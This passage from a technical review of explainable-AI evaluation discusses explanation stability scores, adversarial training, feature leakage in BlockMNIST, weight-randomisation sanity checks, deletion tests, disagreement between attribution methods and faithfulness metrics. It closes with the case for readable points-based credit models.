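For each kind, they measure the drift Δ, the average distance the explanation moves, and convert it into the score 1/(1 + Δ) introduced earlier. A drift of 0.25 gives a score of 1/1.25 = 0.8, and a drift of 1 gives 0.5. A Lipschitz bound guarantees a minimum score. If the Lipschitz constant L is 2.5 and the input changes by at most 0.1, the drift is at most 0.25, so the score is at least 0.8.

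The paper also states a theorem that if a model is robust, meaning its output changes little, the explanation also changes little. This holds only for explanations that depend only on the model's output, so it does not cover gradients or SHAP values. The ripple formula, for example, has slopes of 13 and −7 at points with almost the same score.

No single value of the index can serve as a pass mark, because drift measured with an ordinary distance depends on the units of the attributions. If the lender divided every loan score and its cut-off by 10, all the decisions would stay the same, but a drift of 0.25 would become 0.025 and the reliability would rise from 0.80 to 0.98. Sengupta and colleagues left images out of their main comparison because drift for images is not directly comparable with drift for tables or time series.

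Their image test used a ResNet-18 network and CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. Integrated Gradients scored 0.992 for input noise, 0.987 for model updates and 0.812 for redundancy. Ghorbani and colleagues searched for the most damaging change instead of adding random noise, so these high scores do not contradict their results. The scores also do not show that the explanations were faithful, and in a deletion test the prediction did not fall steadily.

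Another experiment measured stability and usefulness together. The last column below gives R², the share of the target's variation that a model could predict from only the highest-ranked features.

| Explanation | Drift under input noise | Reliability over time | R² from top features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.136 | 0.205 | 0.869 |
| The average attribution, repeated for every input | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.228 |
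| A constant | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

The constant explanation had a perfect score but was useless. The most useful explanation had by far the lowest reliability over time. This may not be a fault, because consecutive time steps are different inputs and the correct explanation may differ between them.

The same caution applies to the benchmark's best scores, which belong to MCIR, a method by the same researchers. MCIR's drift is zero by construction, so its perfect scores are not an experimental result. The paper's main table is also hard to use because it labels some numbers as drift while an appendix treats them as reliability scores, and a high value means the opposite on each measure.

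For a reviewer, the main gap is that the index does not record whether the prediction changed. An explanation therefore scores lower even when it changed because the model's prediction did.

### How adversarial training smooths gradients

If the model itself responds too sharply to small changes, developers can retrain it to resist them. The usual method is adversarial training. Boychev (2023), in *Interpretable Computer Vision Models through Adversarial Training*, sets out the procedure:

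1. Take a batch of training images and add a small random change to each one.
2. Compute how the model's error depends on each pixel, and adjust the change so that the error grows.
3. If the change is now larger than a set limit, shrink it to the limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. Boychev used 20 rounds.
5. Adjust the model's weights to reduce its error on the altered images, and move on to the next batch.

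In symbols, training looks for the weights W that achieve

min over W of [ max over δ of loss(F(x + δ, W), y) ], with the size of δ at most ε

where x is the image, y is its correct label, F is the model and δ is the change.

This training discourages steep slopes because even small slopes add up over thousands of pixel values. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total. If the error has a slope of 1 for every value, an attacker who moves each value by only 0.009 in the direction that increases the error raises it by about 28. To prevent this, training has to flatten the slopes, especially for pixels that do little to identify the object. The remaining gradient is smaller and less noisy.

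Adversarial training also tends to make the gradient more informative. In *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021) compared the gradient at an image with the gradient at the nearest point where the model's answer changes. The second gradient shows which direction separates the two answers. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the average distance between the two gradients was 8.48 for an ordinary network and 0.41, 1.61 and 2.25 for three adversarially trained networks. Part of this drop may reflect smaller gradients, since two small gradients cannot be far apart.

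Wang and colleagues also prove that if the gradient can change by at most λ per unit of distance (the Lipschitz bound), and the nearest point where the answer changes is a distance d away, the gradients at the input and at that point differ by at most λ × d. A developer who cannot retrain the model can use their alternative method, which finds a nearby altered image with a different answer and adds up the gradients between it and the original. Finding the nearest such image is too slow for large networks, so they run several attacks and use the closest image found.

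Adversarial training does not guarantee stable explanations. It penalises changes that increase the model's error, and a ripple of 0.01 hardly affects the error. Wang and colleagues therefore treat the robustness of predictions and of attributions as separate properties.

### A test with a known right answer

A smoother heatmap is not necessarily more faithful. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) tested faithfulness directly in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* They built a data set, BlockMNIST, in which they knew which pixels mattered. Each image has two square blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other contains the same meaningless pattern of lines in every image. The digit is on top in half the images and at the bottom in the rest.

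Ordinary and adversarially trained networks both reached 99.99% accuracy. When the researchers blanked out the meaningless block, the predictions stayed the same on almost every image, so an explanation of what decided the answer should highlight only the digit. The gradients of the adversarially trained networks did so, but those of the ordinary networks highlighted both blocks.

The researchers suspected that the gradients were highlighting places where the digit appears in other images, and they called this feature leakage. To check, they made a second data set in which the digit was always on top. The gradients of ordinary networks then highlighted only the digit. In the original data set, leakage also affected Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and three other attribution methods when used on ordinary networks.

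For a simplified version of the problem, Shah and colleagues proved that a very wide network with one hidden layer has an optimal solution whose gradient is equally large in every block where the signal could appear. With five possible blocks, four fifths of the highlighting falls on blocks that contain no signal in the image being explained. In their experiment with this design, ordinary networks behaved as the theorem describes, while an adversarially trained one highlighted the correct block.

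A gradient measures how the score would respond to a change, and drawing part of a digit in the other block could well change the score, so the leaking gradients are not false. The leaking map is wrong only as an explanation of what in this image led to the prediction, which is what most users want to know. The loan example had the same ambiguity between slopes and attributions.

Real photographs have no known right answer, so the researchers used a retraining test. They ranked each image's pixels by gradient size and made two new data sets, one with only the top-ranked pixels and one with only the bottom-ranked pixels. They trained a new network on each, then subtracted the accuracy for the bottom-ranked pixels from the accuracy for the top-ranked pixels. A positive difference means the top-ranked pixels carry more information about the class.

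On CIFAR-10 with 20% of the pixels kept, the difference was roughly −5, 2 and 1 percentage points for ordinary networks of three designs, and about 15 points for adversarially trained versions. The negative value means that the pixels ranked least important were better for recognising the object than those ranked most important. This is weaker evidence than BlockMNIST because the retrained networks may use different pixels from the network being explained. Shah and colleagues accept this limitation, which is why they built a data set with a known answer.

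### What robustness costs and where it helps

In Boychev's CIFAR-10 experiment, adversarial training greatly improved accuracy under attack but reduced it on ordinary images.

| Model | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.2% | 0.36% |
| Adversarial training | 85% | 64.6% |

The error rate on ordinary images more than doubled, from 6.8% to 15%. The 20 rounds of attack also made each update take roughly 20 times as much computation. The exact increase in error is uncertain because the comparison involves only one network of each kind, and the paper's text gives the ordinary network's accuracy as 92.7%, which implies an error rate of 7.3% rather than 6.8%. The robust network's attributions looked smoother, but smoothness bears more on plausibility than on faithfulness.

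A developer has to decide whether the better explanations from adversarial training are worth more wrong answers. The tradeoff may be worthwhile where attacks are a serious threat. A hospital that faces no attackers would be giving up correct diagnoses for clearer heatmaps, and could first try an explanation method that works better on the existing model. Adversarial training also produces a different model, whose cleaner gradients don't show why the old model made a particular decision.

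Adversarial training may also reduce accuracy more for some classes than for others. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) cites studies in which it widened accuracy gaps between classes.

The experiments with BlockMNIST, ImageNet and CIFAR-10 used image networks that are small by 2026 standards, so they are weak evidence about today's largest models. The benefit also may not extend beyond images. Cresswell argues that in images, the features that survive adversarial training tend to match patterns people can see, but that other kinds of data lack this match. With those kinds of data, adversarial training can make explanations less faithful. Cresswell reviews other people's experiments and deliberately looks for harmful interactions, so the paper shows that the harm can happen but not how often.

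The argument is plausible because "a change that should not matter" is much easier to define for images than for text or loan data. Faint noise does not turn a picture of a dog into a picture of a cat, but deleting the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and one extra missed payment is a real difference between two borrowers. If developers train a model to ignore small changes in wording or payment history, they may teach it to ignore information it needs.

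### Whether an explanation should stay still

Researchers disagree about how much stability to demand. Sengupta and colleagues call reliability "necessary but not sufficient" for a useful explanation. Stability matters because, as Subhash and colleagues note, people assume an explanation of one case also applies to similar cases, and may act wrongly if it does not. Unstable explanations are also easier for an attacker to manipulate.

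The opposing argument is that a faithful explanation of an unstable model must also be unstable, because an explanation that stayed the same would hide the model's instability. The SMOTE results also suggested this, and Shah and colleagues treat it as a matter of logic.

An explanation can be correct without being stable under small input changes. Suppose a lender looks only at savings when income is below $20,000, and only at debt when income is $20,000 or more. Two applicants have low savings and high debts, and their incomes are $19,999 and $20,001. The lender refuses the first because of savings and the second because of debt. Both explanations are correct even though the applicants are almost identical, and giving the same explanation for both decisions would be wrong about at least one of them.

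Fixing the model first, the usual response to such cases, is right if the jump at $20,000 is an accident of training, because applicants with nearly equal incomes should not face unrelated tests. Subhash and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Tan and Tian that robust models give more robust explanations, so smoothing the model may also stabilize its explanations. But some jumps are deliberate. If the law sets different requirements above and below an income limit, the model should apply different criteria on each side, and the explanation should change accordingly.

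Another option is to smooth the explanation by averaging it over many nearby inputs. This helps when the detail it removes is too fine to matter, as in the ripple formula, where averaging gives a slope of 3 almost everywhere. That average is more stable than the exact slope and predicts the effect of a realistic change much better. Subhash and colleagues report that smoothing can improve stability and faithfulness together. However, smoothing is misleading where the model switches rules. At the $20,000 limit, it would attribute both refusals about equally to savings and debt, which is wrong in each case.

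In *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020) avoid much of the conflict. They fit a simple model to imitate a complex one, as LIME does, but they imitate the whole complex model and prepare the simple one for changes in the data. For each example, they look for the small change that makes the two models disagree most, then adjust the simple model to reduce the disagreement.

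Suppose income and debt always match in the lender's data and the model uses only debt. An explanation that uses only income reproduces every decision in that data and looks faithful, but it fails for applicants whose income and debt differ. Training against small changes exposes the error, because changing debt alone affects the model's output but not the explanation's. Lakkaraju and colleagues prove that if the average worst-case disagreement between the explanation and the model is at most ε, then a small change to one feature affects both equally to within 2ε on average.

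They tested the method on health, criminal justice and education data, building explanations on one group of people and checking them on another, such as patients from a different county. The explanations held up substantially better than those from LIME and SHAP, and were at least as faithful on the original group. This supports requiring only that an explanation still agree with the model after a small change, whether or not the model's behaviour has changed. The explanation itself need not stay the same.

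### Recording the prediction and the explanation together

A stability score on its own, whether it is the reliability index or CIES, cannot separate a faulty explainer from a changeable model. A reviewer can do so more often by recording both results for every altered input:

1. **Choose changes that should not matter.** Someone who knows the subject should set the size, for example by varying income by up to $100 or adding the amount of noise that a sensor normally produces.
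2. **Measure the explainer's own noise.** Rerun the explainer on the unaltered input, as in the earlier checks, then keep the random seed and the reference data fixed.
3. **Decide in advance what counts as a change.** For the prediction, this could be a new label or a shift of more than 0.05 in probability. For the explanation, it could be a new leading feature. Small changes in the scores are often correct, because the input itself has changed.
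4. **Make at least 100 altered copies and count the four combinations.** If none of 100 random copies shows a change, the true rate could still be about 3%. Where someone has a motive to manipulate the explanation, the reviewer should also search for the worst change, as Ghorbani and colleagues did.

| Prediction | Explanation | What it can mean | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | The model and the explainer are both steady here, or the explanation ignores the input | Run a deletion test, and check that the explanation differs for a very different input |
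| Same | Changed | The explainer is unstable, or the model reached the same answer by another route | Change the features named in each explanation and see whether the prediction responds |
| Changed | Changed | The model is sensitive here, and the explanation may be following it correctly | Treat the decision as borderline and examine the model before blaming the explainer |
| Changed | Same | The explanation misses what changed, or the score barely moved but crossed a cut-off | Check whether the attributions account for the change in the score |

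The last row is not always a fault. In the loan example, applicants on either side of the cut-off correctly get the same slopes.

The second row needs the most care because both readings are common and the counts alone don't show which is correct. For the two applicants near $20,000, the reviewer can raise each one's savings and change nothing else. If this reverses only the first refusal, and lowering the debts reverses only the second, both explanations are right and the model has a sharp boundary at $20,000. If raising savings reverses both refusals, the debt explanation is wrong or incomplete.

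## Checking that the explanation method reports what the model does

A lender's explanations can be false even if it has cleaned its labels, ruled out shortcuts, got the same ranking of features after every retraining and seen no change under small amounts of noise. The method that produces the explanations may compute something other than what the reader assumes. If the model were a formula with two weights, anyone could notice this by comparing the explanation with the formula. Nobody can make that comparison with an opaque model, so the lender has to rely on a post hoc explanation, which is only an estimate.

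Part of the uncertainty is sampling error. In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) ran SHAP and LIME 50 times on each of 50 cases from four data sets and counted how many top features kept clearly separate scores across the runs. On two of the data sets, SHAP gave practically identical numbers every time, while LIME's scores overlapped more. But a method that makes the same mistake in every run would also look perfect on this test. People can also manipulate explanations, which is a reason for reviewers to run the explainer themselves.

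### Randomising the model's weights

If an explanation describes what a model has learned, destroying what the model has learned should change the explanation. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into a test for image networks:

1. Compute the heatmap for an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and compute the heatmap again.
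3. Randomise the next layer too, and continue until no trained weights remain.
4. Compare each new heatmap with the original.

Replacing the weights 3 and 1 in the loan formula with −0.5 and 2 changes its slopes to −0.5 and 2. An explanation method that still reported slopes of 3 and 1 could not be describing what the new formula does.

The heatmaps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed as they should. Those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Guided Backpropagation with Grad-CAM, hardly changed. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that outlines the objects in a picture without using any model or training data. Such heatmaps look convincing because people expect a bird classifier to use the bird's outline.

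Some methods, such as Integrated Gradients, gave mixed results. The shape of the bird stayed visible in the heatmap after several blocks of layers had lost their learned weights, but the signs of the attributions were scrambled almost immediately. Integrated Gradients multiplies a gradient by the input, so the image can remain visible even when the gradient is meaningless, and a person looking at the heatmap could easily miss the scrambled signs.

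Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. If a heatmap stays the same after a network is retrained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses, it cannot be explaining how the scans relate to the diagnoses. Guided Backpropagation's heatmaps did change in this test, but they still marked plausible parts of the image.

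Failing the weight test is not always conclusive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the data and the task. It used pictures containing more than one object, such as a shape and a digit, and trained a separate network to name each. Guided Backpropagation then highlighted the object that decided the label, and its heatmaps clearly differed from those of an untrained network. In a photograph with one object, a trained and an untrained network may both respond most to that object's outline, so similar heatmaps are weaker evidence against the method than they seem. A reviewer should therefore run the test on the images or records that the model will handle.

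Passing the randomisation test proves even less, because an explainer that is always wrong can pass. Suppose one always swaps the two slopes in the loan formula, reporting 1 for income and 3 for savings. Randomising the weights still changes its output, so it passes. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to its own heatmaps, found low similarity after randomisation, and took this to suggest that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. But the test shows only that the heatmaps depend on the weights in some way.

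### Why deletion tests can mislead

Deletion tests come closer to measuring faithfulness because they check whether the named features affect the output. Their main weakness is that they create unnatural inputs. Suppose an explanation says that a lender refused a 19-year-old because of a short credit history. To test this, the reviewer replaces the applicant's one year of history with the average of 12 years. The altered record describes someone who began borrowing at seven. The training data contained nobody like that, so training did not constrain how the model would score such a record. A sharp change in the score may reflect either the importance of credit history or the strangeness of the record.

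One remedy is to delete the features from all the data and retrain the model. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) describes a method of this kind called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". Inputs with those features missing are no longer unusual for the retrained model, because it was trained on many of them, but it is a different model from the original. If income and debt always match in the data, a model retrained without income can use debt instead and lose no accuracy, even if the original relied entirely on income. Retraining also requires access that outside reviewers often lack.

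Deletion can also miss features when either one alone is enough to produce the decision. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with low savings or high debt, and an applicant has both. Raising only the savings or lowering only the debt doesn't change the refusal, so both features look irrelevant unless the reviewer changes them together.

A reviewer can reduce these problems without retraining the model. Replacing a value with one from a similar real applicant is less likely to produce an impossible record than replacing it with an average. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen features shows how much of the effect comes from deletion itself. Deleting the leading features in pairs can reveal whether the model uses one in place of the other.

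### Testing on a known answer

The most direct test uses a problem where the right explanation is known, as in the experiments with planted shortcuts and with BlockMNIST. Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, reports that in Guidotti's tests of this kind, explainers that score features missed some relevant features and gave others the wrong weight. Explainers that produce rules failed to recover all the features in the true rules as the number of features grew. Such tests are still uncommon. Stefanowski cites a review of 381 papers on explainable AI in which only 5% explicitly focused on evaluating the methods in depth.

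A known-answer test has to separate the explainer's mistakes from the model's. If a researcher trains a network on labels generated from a formula, the network may learn a different rule that gives similar answers, and a faithful explanation would then differ from the formula. A lender can avoid this by writing a rule by hand, with about as many features as the real model, and running the explainer directly on it, so that any error comes from the explainer. If the explainer fails on this simple rule, there is little reason to trust it on the real model, but passing does not guarantee that it will work on a large network.

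### When explanation methods disagree

Many people check an explanation by running a second method. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation tools. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

The researchers turned the interviewees' descriptions of disagreement into measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts only the shared features that have the same rank in both, and sign agreement counts only those that push the output in the same direction in both. In the loan example, the slopes 3 and 1 and the attributions −6 and +1 both put income first and savings second, so feature agreement and rank agreement are 1. Sign agreement is only 0.5, because income has a positive slope but lowered this applicant's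 score. Both explanations are right, but an interviewee who described a similar conflict over a loan refusal, with bankruptcy counting towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another, concluded that only the first could be trusted.

Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP and several based on gradients:

- **Criminal justice records with seven features:** feature agreement on the top five was fairly high. This means little, because two lists of five drawn from seven features must share at least three, and random lists would score 0.71 on average.
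- **News articles:** rank agreement on the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. This is low, but a word that moves by a single place counts as a disagreement.
- **Photographs:** LIME and SHAP scored whole patches of the image and had a feature agreement of 0.95. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad scored single pixels, and the correlation between their rankings was 0.001.

On the criminal justice records, plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients agreed strongly with gradient × input, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. The first pair measures slopes and the second measures contributions relative to a baseline, so at least some of the disagreement arises because the methods measure different quantities.

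People had no reliable way to settle such conflicts. In a separate study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations. Participants often chose a method for its theory or publication date, or because its explanation matched their intuition. Relying on intuition favors plausible explanations, whether or not they are faithful. The paper's best-known figure, that 86% used arbitrary rules of thumb or did not know how to resolve disagreements, comes from only the 14 participants who had met such disagreements in their own work. Seven had personal rules of thumb, five had no method, and two suggested measuring faithfulness.

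### Three chest X-ray models

The choice of explanation method can also change which model appears to have the steadier explanations. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, trained three networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes, such as normal, pneumonia and tuberculosis. The networks had already been trained on everyday photographs. The researchers first trained them on X-rays with most layers frozen, then unfroze layers and continued training, a stage known as fine-tuning. All three ended with an AUC above 0.99, where 1 is perfect.

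Elangovan and Ting compared each network's heatmaps before and after fine-tuning. They used 2,430 test images that all three networks classified correctly at both stages, so changes in the heatmaps could not come from corrected mistakes. They measured overlap by dividing the area highlighted in both heatmaps by the total area highlighted in either.

The heatmaps came from Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM, two variants of Grad-CAM. Both methods combine a layer's feature maps, each of which shows where in the image the network detected one pattern. Grad-CAM++ gives each map a single weight, while LayerCAM weights each location in a map by the gradient at that location.

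| Network | Overlap with LayerCAM | Overlap with Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 looks the most stable with LayerCAM, while DenseNet201 does with Grad-CAM++. Only these top two networks trade places, and ResNet50V2 comes last both times, although the paper calls the change a complete reversal. The choice of method mattered most for COVID-19 images, where InceptionV3's overlap fell from 0.720 to 0.404.

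The experiment supports the paper's main claim that anyone who calls a model's explanations stable should name the explanation method. It does not show which heatmaps are faithful, because fine-tuning changes the network and a faithful heatmap may have to change too. The overlap also depends on how much of the image a method highlights. Two heatmaps that each cover a random 80% of an image overlap by about 0.67, compared with about 0.18 for two that each cover a random 30%.

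The averages also depend heavily on one disease. Elangovan and Ting gave rare classes more weight to stop common ones from dominating, so tuberculosis supplies 53% of each score with only 4.2% of the test images. They suggest choosing designs such as DenseNet201, whose score barely changed between methods. Three networks and two related methods are weak evidence for that advice, and two methods can give similar stability scores while highlighting different places. It is easier to justify their request that companies name the explanation method when they apply for approval of a medical device, and validate it again if they change it.

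### Whether methods should have to agree

Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, propose agreement as a requirement. Different methods with the same goal should give the same explanation of the same case, within a tolerance:

d(X(z), φ(X̂(z))) < ε

Here X(z) and X̂(z) are two methods' explanations of case z, φ converts the second into the form of the first, d measures the difference between them, and ε is the largest difference the user will accept. The methods should also give different explanations for clearly different cases or models, because methods that agree about everything may be ignoring the model. Before the two methods are compared, each must give similar explanations for similar cases and different explanations for different cases. Schuster and Boge treat the weight randomisation results as failures of this last condition.

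Elangovan and Ting accept the objection that methods measure different things, so disagreement is normal and can be useful, but they see this as a reason to use several methods. The conversion φ partly addresses the objection. In the loan formula, multiplying each slope by the applicant's distance from the average turns 3 and 1 into −6 and +1, which removes the conflict. Schuster and Boge expect that people can usually find a conversion. This seems optimistic for complicated models, where a slope at one point does not determine how far a feature moved the score from the average.

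Explanation methods can also all agree and still be wrong, as Schuster and Boge concede. On BlockMNIST, gradients and five other attribution methods all highlighted the block without a digit when applied to ordinary networks. The method in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) lets developers control during training how much explainers disagree. A model trained for agreement may be easier to explain, but the agreement is weak evidence that the explanations are correct, because the training aimed to produce it.

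Comparing explanation methods is more useful for finding errors than for confirming explanations. If two methods measure the same thing for the same case and give contradictory results, at least one is wrong. Agreement is stronger evidence when the methods work in different ways, such as SHAP and directly changing the input, than when both start from the same gradient.

Requiring different cases to get different explanations can also rule out correct explanations. The slopes 3 and 1 are correct for every loan applicant, but a strict version of the rule would reject them because they are always the same. Schuster and Boge's weaker version permits identical explanations only occasionally, so it would still reject the slopes of a linear model.

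### When the tests of faithfulness disagree

The faithfulness scores used to judge explanation methods also conflict. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) introduced LATEC, a benchmark that covers 17 explanation methods, 20 metrics and 7,560 combinations of methods, metrics, models and data. The paper tested whether the metrics ranked each method more consistently than chance would. For four of the methods on images, including DeepLIFT and gradient × input, the rankings passed this test in only about 27% of cases, compared with the roughly 10% expected from purely random rankings.

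An average rank can hide disagreement between metrics. On images, a method for transformer networks called LRP Attention ranked first on three of the 11 faithfulness metrics, 16th on two and last on another. Its average rank of 7.5 suggests a middling method, but almost none of its individual ranks were close to that. Klein and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the spread of the ranks along with the average. Expected Gradients, a relative of SHAP, was their best all-round method for faithfulness and stability. But LATEC only compares methods with each other, so even the top method could be unfaithful.

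*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that metrics can conflict even without measurement error. In its example, a model gives an input with four features a score of 20. Removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The table compares three explanations of that score.

| Attributions | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Drop when only the top two remain (lower is better) | Drop when the top two are removed (higher is better) |
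|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation scores best on a different measure. The first predicts exactly what happens when someone removes a single feature. The second gives the pair of features that best supports the score on its own, and the third gives the pair whose removal does the most damage. These are three different claims about the model, and a list of attributions does not show which one is meant. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that people should choose the measure based on which claim is needed in their setting.

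When US lenders refuse credit, they must send the applicant a notice. The official interpretation of the rules requires reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", but it does not prescribe a method for choosing them. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed naming the factors with the largest Shapley values. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points of risk, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit applications add 2.5. The Shapley values are then 2 each for short history and heavy use, 3 for missed payments and 2.5 for recent applications, so a notice with two reasons names missed payments and recent applications. But correcting either the short history or the heavy use would remove 4 points, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the record of credit use contained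 an error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Shapley values correctly divide the total among the factors, but the applicant needs to know which correction would help most, and that division may not show it. Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one separately can also fail, because when either of two factors is enough to produce the result, correcting only one changes nothing.

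Once the lender states what an explanation's numbers measure, checking them against the model can show that they are wrong, so Shanklin and colleagues do not imply that every explanation is faithful in some sense. If the lender says the third explanation in the table gives the effect of removing each feature separately, that explanation is wrong about feature 1, because removing that feature lowers the score by 12, not 2.

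### Why one trust score is not enough

Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, combine stability and faithfulness into a single Trust Score:

T = αR + βF, with α + β = 1

R is robustness, or how little the explanation changes under input noise, and F is fidelity, measured by deletion. Both weights are 0.5 by default. An explanation that never changes and has nothing to do with the model has R = 1 and F = 0, so it scores 0.5. A moderately stable and moderately faithful explanation, with R = 0.5 and F = 0.5, gets the same score. Changing the weights would separate these two cases but create other ties. The Explanation Reliability Index avoids this particular problem because it is not presented as a measure of faithfulness.

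The framework's results show how a combined score can hide a serious error. Ralinirina and colleagues tested it on 253 records about food security in Madagascar, with 83 features and four levels of malnutrition. Their fidelity formula is

F = 1 − |f(x) − f(x without the top features)| / |f(x)|

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. They say that a value near 1 means that removing the named features noticeably changes the prediction. The formula does the opposite, giving 1 when removing the features changes nothing. It therefore rewards explanations that name irrelevant features.

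The error changes which explainer scores best for the neural network. Removing LIME's top three features changed the prediction by 1.6% on average, while removing SHAP's top three changed it by 16.1%. The last column below replaces F with 1 − F, so that a bigger effect gets a higher score.

| Explainer | Robustness | Average fidelity as printed | Published Trust Score | Trust Score with fidelity reversed |
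|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.738 | 0.885 | 0.812 | 0.43 |
| SHAP | 0.694 | 0.764 | 0.729 | 0.47 |

A reader who saw only 0.812 and 0.729 would choose LIME and have no way to notice the problem.

The robustness part can also mislead. For some records, SHAP gave every feature of a boosted-tree model a score of zero. To avoid dividing by zero, the framework adds the same tiny number to each score and rescales them, which gives every feature equal importance. If the scores are zero again after the noise, the two explanations match perfectly, so an empty explanation can count as completely stable. SHAP's robustness for this model was 0.978, the highest in the study.

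For the same model, fidelity stayed at about 0.620 whether the researchers removed the top three features or 82 of the 83. They attribute this to the model's extreme confidence. The model may instead have relied on very few features, all of them among the top three. Removing three random features would help distinguish between these two causes. If that also changed the prediction by 38%, the test could not distinguish good explanations from bad ones. If the prediction barely changed, the explainers had probably found the features that mattered.

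An audit should report stability and faithfulness separately. It should give the raw change in the prediction when the features highlighted by the explanation are altered, alongside the change when random features are altered. It should also name the explanation method, its settings and the claim that each test checks. If a policy requires a single pass mark, stability and faithfulness should each have a minimum score, so that high stability cannot compensate for an explanation unrelated to the model.

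## Choosing a model whose decisions can be read directly

A lender whose model is simple enough to read doesn't need a separate method to explain it. People call such a model transparent, but "transparency" can also mean access to a model's internals, documentation of its data and training, or disclosure to the person affected. *A Review of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Kabir, Hossain and Andersson, 2025) defines transparency as the openness of a model's structure and parameters, and cites neural networks as an example of models that lack it. But a developer can publish every weight of a neural network without making it any easier to read.

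A simple model can also be secret. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) discusses COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The documentation for COMPAS suggests that people could read the model if its owner published it.

| Kind of transparency | What it lets someone verify about an explanation | What remains unverified |
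|---|---|---|
| Readable model | Whether the stated reasons match the rule | Whether the rule is a good one |
| Access to internals | Whether the explanation passes deletion and weight randomisation tests | Anything those tests miss |
| Documentation of data and training | Whether bad labels, shortcuts or an odd reference group could have affected it | Whether the explanation of a particular decision is faithful |
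| Disclosure to the person affected | Whether the lender had the right facts about that person | Whether the stated reasons are the real ones |

### The case for readable models

Rudin argues that developers should build readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. If a post hoc explanation matched a model in every case, it could replace the model. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. One that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the user cannot tell which cases those are.

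An explanation can also match a model's predictions while using different features from the model. Most models that predict arrests use age and criminal history but not race. Because both are correlated with race, an explainer could imitate the predictions fairly well using race. Rudin criticises the news organisation ProPublica for using an explainer of this kind to conclude that COMPAS depends on race.

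With a readable model, the explanation is the computation itself, so it cannot be unfaithful. Suppose a lender adds up risk points and refuses anyone with 3 or more:

| Applicant's record | Points |
|---|---|
| Missed a payment in the past year | 2 |
| Debt payments above 40% of income | 2 |
| Credit history shorter than two years | 1 |
| Savings of at least three months' income | −1 |

An applicant has missed no payments, spends 45% of income on debt, and has a one-year credit history and no savings. The score is 0 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 3, so the lender refuses the loan. That sum is the whole explanation, and it needs no sampling or reference data. If the refusal letter blamed missed payments, the applicant could see that this was false. They could also work out that lower debt payments, a longer history or enough savings would each have reversed the decision.

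This guarantee covers the full calculation but not every summary of it. A letter naming only the debt would be true, but the applicant would not learn from it that saving more would also have worked.

A points card is also equally faithful for everyone. Cresswell cites a study that found post hoc explanations of neural networks are often more faithful for some groups than for others.

Rudin goes too far in writing that explanations of opaque models "must be wrong". The argument holds for explanations that try to imitate a whole model, but a narrower statement, such as "with $1,000 less debt, you would have qualified", can be exactly true of a model with billions of weights. Anyone who can run the model can check it. Rudin objects that the smallest sufficient change may differ from person to person, and that such statements do not help a decision-maker weigh facts outside the database. These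 are good reasons to want more information, but they do not make the statement false.

### Keeping the model short

Developers do not have to write readable rules by hand. A computer can search for the rule that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × size of the model

where the size could be the number of if-then rules, and λ sets how much each one must contribute. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point, or 10 decisions in 1,000.

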